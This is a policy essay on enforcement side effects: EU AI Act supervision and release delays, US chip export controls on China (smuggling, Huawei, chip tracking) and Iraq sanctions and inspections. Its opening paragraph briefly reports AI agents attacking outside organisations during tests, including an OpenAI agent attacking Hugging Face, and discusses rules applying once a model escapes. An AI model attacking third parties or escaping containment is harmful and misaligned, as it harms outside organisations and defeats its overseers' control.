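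The safety questions followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, including an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. Under the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not require better containment beforehand.

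So far, the largest developers have received the closest attention. That may change if the Commission lacks the staff to examine them properly. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A large developer can afford specialists to argue each technical point with the few officials who can follow it.

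Enforcement is also uneven between countries. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek after it launched its chatbot in January 2025, but anyone could still download its models, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out. In such cases, firms outside the enforcer's reach, whatever their size, have an advantage over European developers that comply.

### Late arrivals in Europe

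Developers can also respond to European rules by launching elsewhere first. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared the releases of 375 language models between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, according to Euronews (2026). Because the maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover, a company with few European customers may risk a large fine for little business. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than websites with a large share, and they suggest the same reason.

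The timing doesn't support blaming the AI Act for most of the delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, although some companies may have held models back earlier in anticipation. In the first five months of 2026, with those duties in force, GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or Britain. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers several possible explanations for this, including better-organised companies and clearer guidance on how privacy law applies to language models. It adds that US national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access. The data end before the Commission could impose fines, so they can't show how developers respond once fines are possible.

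It is easy to confirm that a product is missing from Europe, but usually only the company explains why. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to European iPhones and iPads that autumn. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law meant to open the largest technology platforms to rivals. The company said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting other assistants safely.

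Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, so neither the AI Act nor privacy law can have ruled it out altogether. A dispute over competition rules is a plausible explanation, but Apple may still have had a lawful way to launch. Apple gains if rivals get less access to its phones, and disappointed customers put pressure on regulators. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had already asked whether companies had strategic reasons for delays they blamed on European law. The Apple case also doesn't fit the claim that regulation protects large firms, because the competition rules were written to restrain them.

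### Thresholds, earlier concentration and privacy

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that a start-up that builds on someone else's model has none of the duties reserved for systemic-risk models. It may even gain, because the Act obliges the model's provider to give it technical information, and it can use a channel the European Commission set up in August 2026 to report a provider that breaks the rules. For a developer that crosses the systemic-risk threshold, compliance is a small part of the total cost. If a training run costs €50 million, another invented figure, the €2 million of fixed costs in the earlier example adds 4 per cent. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will cross the threshold unless it is raised. The Commission has to adjust it when necessary, and if it is slow to do so, those developers will bear duties meant for much larger ones.

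The AI Act did not create the concentration in frontier AI, which existed before the Act's duties began. Eight months earlier, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models. The cost of computing is a better explanation. Regulation could still make the leaders harder to catch, but to show that, researchers would need to find developers that could afford the computing and gave up because of the rules.

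The comparison should also include GDPR's benefits. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps will eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 per cent. This estimate assumes that GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, and it excludes what people gain from better privacy. The same study found that apps became less intrusive after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

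Websites' cuts in the number of vendors they used improved privacy, because fewer companies received each visitor's data, but also raised Google's share. Across all vendors, both effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, though some of each remained in advertising. Stricter enforcement might have preserved more of the privacy gain, but it would probably have preserved more of Google's advantage too, unless regulators also made it easier for websites to trust small vendors.

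## US chip export controls on China

The United States cannot order Chinese developers to stop training a model, but since October 2022 it has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore argues that the controls are aimed at AI and only incidentally at the chip industry.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia and a few other American companies design the leading AI chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and come mainly from South Korea. The United States has direct authority over its own designers and toolmakers, and it extends its rules to many foreign products made with American technology. So a Chinese company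 that cannot buy from Nvidia cannot simply have TSMC make chips to its own design.

The controls also affect US allies. The Cairo Review's 2025 critique *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### Four years of changing rules

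The first controls limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within those limits. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress in 2025 that officials had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that period. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

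| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Limits tightened to cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | More restrictions on chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" sets up worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
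| July 2025 | Government agrees to let H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on computing rented abroad; diffusion rule formally rescinded |

The diffusion rule sorted countries into tiers, with free access for close allies and quotas for most others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule stayed on the books until November 2026, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied, although its end is usually dated to May 2025.

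The H200 licences capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and gave the government 25 per cent. The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent got all 150,000 it asked for, although the Pentagon already listed it as a company linked to China's military. Alibaba, which the Pentagon did not list at the time, got 75,000 of the about 950,000 it asked for. The records include no reason for the difference.

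Congress was moving to take back some of this discretion in December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The others would require location checks on exported chips and press allies to restrict chipmaking tools. None of the three had become law yet.

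### Smuggling and rented computing

Smuggling is the most direct form of displacement. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server company over an alleged $300 million scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases had to use shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later.

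*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power smugglers have brought into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured by peak speed, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false or failed cases, then scaled it up to 530,000 by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells in a year, which gave 700,000.

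Several of these inputs are weak. The detection rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not chips. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and neither is proven. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

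Other estimates of smuggling give only limited support because they partly rely on one another. A model from the think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its own figure on that model, and Epoch AI drew on it for the count of dealers. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia calls the known diversion a drop in the ocean, which is hard to reconcile with alleged diversion equal to a quarter of the computing power China got from legal imports and its own factories.

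The H20 ban of April to July 2025 illustrates how a tighter rule can push buyers towards more powerful chips than the ones it bans. China had been importing very roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents of H20s a quarter. During the three months of the ban, smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The most popular was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Some of this smuggling would have happened without the ban, so not all of it replaced H20s, but it was large enough to make up for much of the loss.

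Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which was generally legal. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026, out of 4.6 million in all. The institute forecast that the rented total would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

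The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives companies with Chinese parents more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the smuggling risk, so buyers there who broke no rule now face delays. The rule may not survive a lawsuit, because it raises the same legal doubt about remote access as the order against Fable 5. The Commerce Department had lobbied for a new law to give it this power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

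### The growth of Huawei

Critics of the controls point above all to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei's engineers early access that it did not give Nvidia. Developers who have rewritten their software for a new chip have less reason to switch back to the old one.

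Much of Huawei's early growth relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that without its stockpile of these parts, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

Huawei's output is also still small in terms of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, the share could stay near 1 per cent through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China is expected to make for it in 2028, the share would reach about 11 per cent.

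China's own policy also helped Huawei. In January 2026 the Chinese government told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary, such as for university research. Reuters later reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. For most of 2026, the Chinese government kept out chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. It is unclear whether it would have done so without earlier American restrictions, since it seems to have been rethinking its reliance on foreign chips since the ZTE cut-off.

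### Efficient and open-weight models

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, then among the best open models, on H20 chips it could buy legally. They take this as a sign that better methods were eroding the advantage the controls protected. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links the spread of compute-efficient open-weight models to the change in hardware.

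The controls do not fully explain why Chinese developers train more efficiently or publish their models' weights. Developers everywhere want cheaper training, and Tencent relied largely on techniques that others already used. Companies also publish weights to win users from better-known rivals, and they would have that motive however many chips they had. Attributing the efficiency to the controls would require evidence that Chinese developers improved faster than equally small developers elsewhere that could buy any chips they wanted.

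If the controls did encourage open-weight releases, they would work against their own aim, because a developer that lacks the chips to serve customers worldwide can publish the weights and let customers run the model on their own machines.

### Retaliation, lost sales and distrust

China has responded with export controls of its own. By May 2025, according to The Cairo Review, it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, and the shortages threatened to stop production at electric-car makers. Only some of these restrictions were a response to the chip rules. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, but its rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 came just after President Trump's new tariffs. Carmakers faced the shortages although they had no part in either dispute.

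The H20 ban cost Nvidia a write-off of $4.5 billion, and in the quarter to July 2025 it sold no H20s in China. Yet its data-centre computing revenue was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports, because other customers were buying so much. When sales to China resumed in 2026, they reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2.2 per cent of data-centre revenue. Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly all its chips elsewhere, a lost Chinese order costs it little. The Cairo Review puts the cost to the whole industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no calculation.

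Proposals to track chips added to Chinese distrust, or at least gave it a public justification. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible "backdoor" risks. The regulator cited the lawmakers' proposal and said American experts had described the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025).

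One form of location check needs no satellite receiver in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical cable. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors who visit in person can be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say, the accused filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

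Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

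The bill would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans another bill that would require each advanced chip to check for a valid licence before it connects, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared. But the distrust seems to come mostly from the Chinese government, since Chinese companies ordered 2 million H200s and would be unlikely to do that if they feared hidden switches.

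The evidence of growing secrecy is weaker. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, probably because earlier announcements had led to US sanctions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the chip controls made owners even more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. But the paper's database consistently covered 10 to 20 per cent of China's computing, so it shows no measurable drop in openness.

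### Evidence that the controls bind

China is plainly short of chips, as the controls intended, which makes their side effects harder to condemn. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts for computing. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, citing Epoch AI, puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has spare electricity, but Huawei's chips do much less computing with the same amount of it than Nvidia's newest.

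Chinese developers also say the controls constrain them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 several Chinese AI leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States because of the gap in computing power. One of them, Justin Lin of Alibaba, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the curbs, but Huawei sells an alternative to the restricted chips. Prices are better evidence than either side's statements. The price of Huawei's newest chip rose by about 20 per cent in 2026 because the company could not make enough to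 meet demand.

Lower Chinese spending explains some of the gap. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Chinese companies might have trailed far behind even in an open market. But they also spend less because they can't get the chips, and Alibaba's request for 950,000 chips suggests it would have spent a good deal more.

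The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on a set of benchmarks, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The Institute for Progress, using a different index, puts the Chinese lag at 6.5 months. It estimates that America's roughly 16-fold lead in training compute would by itself put Chinese models 13 months behind, but that Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

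Benchmarks compare individual copies of models, so they don't measure how many copies a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that total computing power matters even when models are equally good, because it determines how widely a country can use them. A country with sixteen times the chips can run more research experiments and more agents at once. On this view, the controls have limited how much AI China can use more than they have limited the capability of its best model. That limit is real, but it does little to prevent harm from a single dangerous model that anyone can download.

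### How much of China's chip growth did the controls cause?

China was building a chip industry well before the US chip controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, so American pressure was already a factor in the years just before the controls.

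Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output grew from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales grew 31 per cent, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. At Nvidia's rate, Huawei would have added about 250,000 chips instead of 700,000. By this rough comparison, the other 450,000, or 64 per cent of the growth, came from causes particular to China. The US controls probably account for well under 64 per cent, because these causes also include Beijing's import limits, its subsidies and the ease of growing fast from a small base.

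The net effect of US export controls on Huawei could be negative. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limit what it can make. In 2026 Huawei was already selling all it could produce, so the extra demand mostly raised prices. Over a longer period, those higher prices pay for new factories, so the controls may add more to Chinese output in 2030 than they did in 2026. Without any US restrictions, TSMC could make Huawei's chips, and Huawei might be a stronger competitor than it is now.

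A better study would compare types of chip. Let A be Chinese makers' share of their home market for the AI chips that the United States controls, and B their share for chips that Beijing subsidises but Washington leaves alone, such as simple ones for cars and appliances. With 0 for the years before the controls and 1 for the years after, the difference-in-differences estimate is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

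If, in an invented example, A rises from 10 to 45 per cent and B from 20 to 35, the method attributes 20 of A's 35 points to the controls. The AI boom is a serious problem for this design because it began within weeks of the first controls and affected only the AI chips. If the controls led Beijing to move subsidies from car chips to AI chips, that would also slow B's growth, and the method would overstate the effect.

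The H20 ban offers a cleaner test over a shorter period. With monthly purchasing records, economists could compare Chinese cloud companies that had relied on the H20 with those that already used Huawei's chips, to see whether the first group switched to other chips, rented chips abroad or waited. But the companies are unlikely to share these records, which might also reveal smuggled chips.

### Is computing power a good proxy for danger?

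Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy assumes the danger from an AI system grows with the computing power used to build it, and that many military uses do not fit this assumption. Some of these uses do not need chips that the controls would block. For example, Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Similarly, a Chinese-made dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train a system that identifies radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

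Gupta and Reddie's second objection, a political one, is that Washington never defined the "weaponisation" it wanted to prevent, so officials had no test to apply when companies asked for looser rules. The debate shifted from threats to industrial advantage, and in December 2025 the government agreed to allow sales of H200s in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie would define the danger by what a system can do and what its users intend, and measure it with regularly updated tests that also account for data and algorithms.

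Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules tied to the scale of training become less effective if progress comes from other sources, such as letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers.

Supporters of the controls can concede that chip limits were never likely to stop small military models, such as one that lets a drone recognise a tank. The limits affect abilities that have so far appeared first in the largest models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. Caputo's objection is stronger against fixed thresholds, like the European Union's 10^25 operations, than against chip limits, because a model that reasons for longer needs more computing each time someone uses it. The tests that Gupta and Reddie propose would measure danger better, but they would not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous system.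 The controls work as well as they do because officials can count chips and customs can stop them, but this also tempts officials to treat the number of chips as the danger itself.

The charge of drift is harder to answer. The case for keeping the H200 from China rests on how much computing power the chips would add. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is a danger, the US government's 25 per cent share of the sales revenue does not reduce it.

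## Sanctions and weapons inspections in Iraq, 1990–2003

In August 1990, days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq that lasted until May 2003. It covered almost all trade, whereas the US chip controls deny China one kind of product. Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for its imports mainly with oil, which it could no longer legally sell.

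### The embargo, the inspectors and oil-for-food

A US-led alliance drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the Council kept the embargo, now to make Iraq disarm. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council left the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the rest. Both could inspect any site in Iraq without notice. Under the resolution, the ban on oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

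The United States, which could veto the lifting of sanctions, weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

From December 1996 the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil again. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN released the money for food, medicine and other approved goods. The 661 Committee, made up of diplomats from the Security Council's member states, could hold up purchases that might have military uses. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the programme and bought $34.5 billion of goods, according to *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the Independent Inquiry Committee led by the American banker Paul Volcker. Much of the rest went to compensation for the invasion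 of Kuwait and relief in the Kurdish north, which Saddam no longer controlled.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country for obstructing inspections. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted that the attack was meant to help UNSCOM complete its mission but appeared to have ended that mission. A year later the UN Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, but Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, under threat of invasion.

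### What enforcement achieved

According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), UNSCOM inspectors had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed the last weapon-usable nuclear material in February 1994. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose existence Iraq had concealed until 1995, and had its main factory demolished.

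UNSCOM still could not account for 550 shells filled with mustard gas, which Iraq said it had lost, or for 500 aerial bombs. The panel accepted that inspectors might never be completely certain, and that the Council would have to decide how much doubt it could tolerate.

In less than four months of work, UNMOVIC found no stockpiles but determined that a new missile, the Al Samoud II, exceeded the range limit. Iraq had not finished destroying these missiles when the inspectors withdrew in March 2003. The United States and Britain then invaded, largely on the grounds that Iraq still had banned weapons.

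The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq's arsenal was essentially destroyed in 1991 and that Saddam ended the nuclear programme that year. Iraq kept its biological programme until about 1995, then dropped it because its discovery would have ruined the chance of ending sanctions. Saddam still hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. The judgements about Saddam's motives rely heavily on interviews with captured officials who feared prosecution, but the physical search also found no stockpiles.

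The 1991 bombing wrecked many of Iraq's weapons factories, inspectors found much of what survived, and the embargo gave Saddam a reason not to start again. Together, these measures largely disarmed Iraq. This was hard to see from outside because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept lying about its past programmes, so the governments that went to war in 2003 to disarm it were not convinced.

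In *End UN Sanctions against Iraq* (1999), the political scientists David Cortright and George Lopez called for suspending sanctions because the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed the current gains. In 2004 they credited sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections and keeping out materials for weapons, according to Notre Dame News' *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*. The two positions are consistent if the controls on military goods produced the benefits and the ban on ordinary trade caused the harm. But Saddam most wanted to sell oil freely, so the ban on ordinary trade was also the main source of pressure on him.

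### Hardship and the ration system

Iraq's national product per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). The report argues that an embargo does the most damage to health when many countries enforce it quickly and completely against a country that depends on imports and is suffering other shocks. All of this was true of Iraq. But the embargo was not the only cause of Iraq's hardship. Real income per person had already fallen by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. Bombing in 1991 then damaged power stations, waterworks and sewage plants.

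The Independent Inquiry Committee (the Volcker inquiry) commissioned experts to study the effects on health and summarised their findings in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). By 1994–95, the average food supply had fallen below 2,000 kilocalories per person a day. The share of young children in southern and central Iraq who were too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition, rose from about 18 per cent in 1991 to over 30 per cent in 1996. After oil-for-food supplies began to arrive in 1997, the average food supply recovered to between 2,500 and 3,000 kilocalories, and by 1999 the share of stunted children had fallen to about 22 per cent. Diets remained poor in vitamins and minerals.

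Most of this food reached people through a ration system that Saddam's government had set up soon after the embargo began. The system probably kept many people alive, but it also made families depend on officials who could threaten to withhold food. The experts considered it predictable that a government so intent on controlling its people would use rations to tighten its hold, but they relied on widespread reports rather than measurements.

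The programme's rules deepened this dependence. To keep hard currency from Saddam, the Council let Iraq import finished goods but did little to restore local production or create jobs, which would have given people an income of their own. Sanctions also left the government with less money for its army and security services, which weakened Saddam against other states. But he may have become stronger relative to his own citizens, who had lost even more.

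### Smuggling, kickbacks and political favours

Iraq earned about $12.8 billion outside the rules, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee, which worked from Iraqi ministry files and bank records.

| Illicit income, billions of dollars | Before oil-for-food | During oil-for-food |
|---|---|---|
| Oil deals with Jordan | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Oil deals with Syria | – | 3.1 |
| Oil deals with Turkey and Egypt | – | 0.9 |
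| Other border trade | – | 1.0 |
| Kickbacks on imported goods | – | 1.6 |
| Surcharges on oil | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.6 | 10.2 |

More than four-fifths of Iraq's illicit income during the Oil-for-Food Programme came from smuggling, which the UN Security Council largely tolerated. Jordan and Turkey suffered heavily from the embargo because they had depended on trade with Iraq. Jordan repeatedly asked for permission to import Iraqi oil, and the Council's sanctions committee, known as the 661 Committee, merely "took note" of its plans. The United States accepted Jordan's and Turkey's trade with Iraq but objected to Syria's, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. The committee decided by consensus, so any member could block an inquiry, including Syria after it joined in 2002.

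The kickbacks were harder to detect. In a hypothetical example, a company that wants $1 million for a shipment of trucks writes a contract for $1.1 million. The UN pays the full price from Iraq's oil money, and the company passes $100,000 to an account that Saddam's government controls. The company loses nothing, but Iraqis get fewer goods for their oil. The inquiry's final report linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers, though some of those companies may not have known what their agents had paid. UN staff sent the 661 Committee at least 70 reports of suspicious prices in 2001 and 2002, but its members seem to have held up only one of those contracts over its price.

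The Council had also let Iraq choose its own customers, so Saddam could reward friendly countries. According to CBS News, Iraq cut out American, British and Japanese buyers and favoured companies from France, Russia and China, which had vetoes on the Council and seemed readier to lift the embargo.

*'Oil for Food' Worked* (Dobbins, 2004) argues that the programme fed Iraqis and kept Saddam from rebuilding his arsenal, and that nobody stole American or UN funds. However, the money was Iraq's, and the kickbacks came out of the budget for food and medicine. According to the Iraq Survey Group, illicit income also paid for conventional arms and missile parts, including at least 380 imported rocket engines. The government evaded the embargo enough to enrich itself and partly rearm, but this did not lead it to restart the banned weapons programmes.

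### Inspectors and spies

UNSCOM was looking for things that Saddam's security services were hiding, so it began to listen to their radios. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors secretly used commercial scanners in 1996 and 1997 to capture the coded messages of his innermost security forces. The same forces protected Saddam, so a message that helped an inspector find a hidden document could also help a foreign government that wanted to overthrow him.

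UNSCOM's former head, Rolf Ekeus, insisted that the UN ran the operation. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, agreed that this was true at first, but said the United States took over in 1998 with the approval of Ekeus's successor, according to an article republished by Global Policy Forum. American spies had also used UNSCOM's remote cameras for a second eavesdropping operation. A US official told Gellman that they did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating. According to a newspaper report summarised in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, UNSCOM did not know about this second operation. The White House would not comment on that claim. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials in Washington described the intelligence they received from inspectors as a by-product of the inspectors' work.

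Newspapers revealed the first operation in January 1999 and reported that the information had helped Washington choose targets for the December bombing. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out by then, but the reports supported its old complaint that they were spies and made it harder for the Council to insist on UNSCOM's return. In March, the UN panel recommended that the inspectors receive intelligence but never provide it, and that more of them be UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. UNMOVIC adopted the second recommendation, but by the time its inspections began, no UN weapons inspector had been able to check for almost four years whether Iraq was rearming.

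### The dispute over child deaths

For many people, the strongest argument against the embargo was the claim that it had killed half a million children. That claim came from surveys of mothers. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares those surveys with later evidence. The rates below are deaths before age five per 1,000 live births.

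| Survey | Before sanctions | Under sanctions | Deaths attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991, all Iraq | 43 | 128 (January to August 1991) | 46,900 |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, 1995, Baghdad | 33 | 245 | 567,000 |
| Unicef and Iraqi government, 1999, centre and south | 56 | 131 (1994–99) | 500,000 |

The Baghdad survey's findings soon came into doubt. When researchers went back with foreign supervisors and Jordanian interviewers, many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in 1995. The 1999 survey looked much stronger. It covered 24,000 households in the centre and south, and independent experts found no fault with its methods, but Saddam's government supplied the interviewers in those regions.

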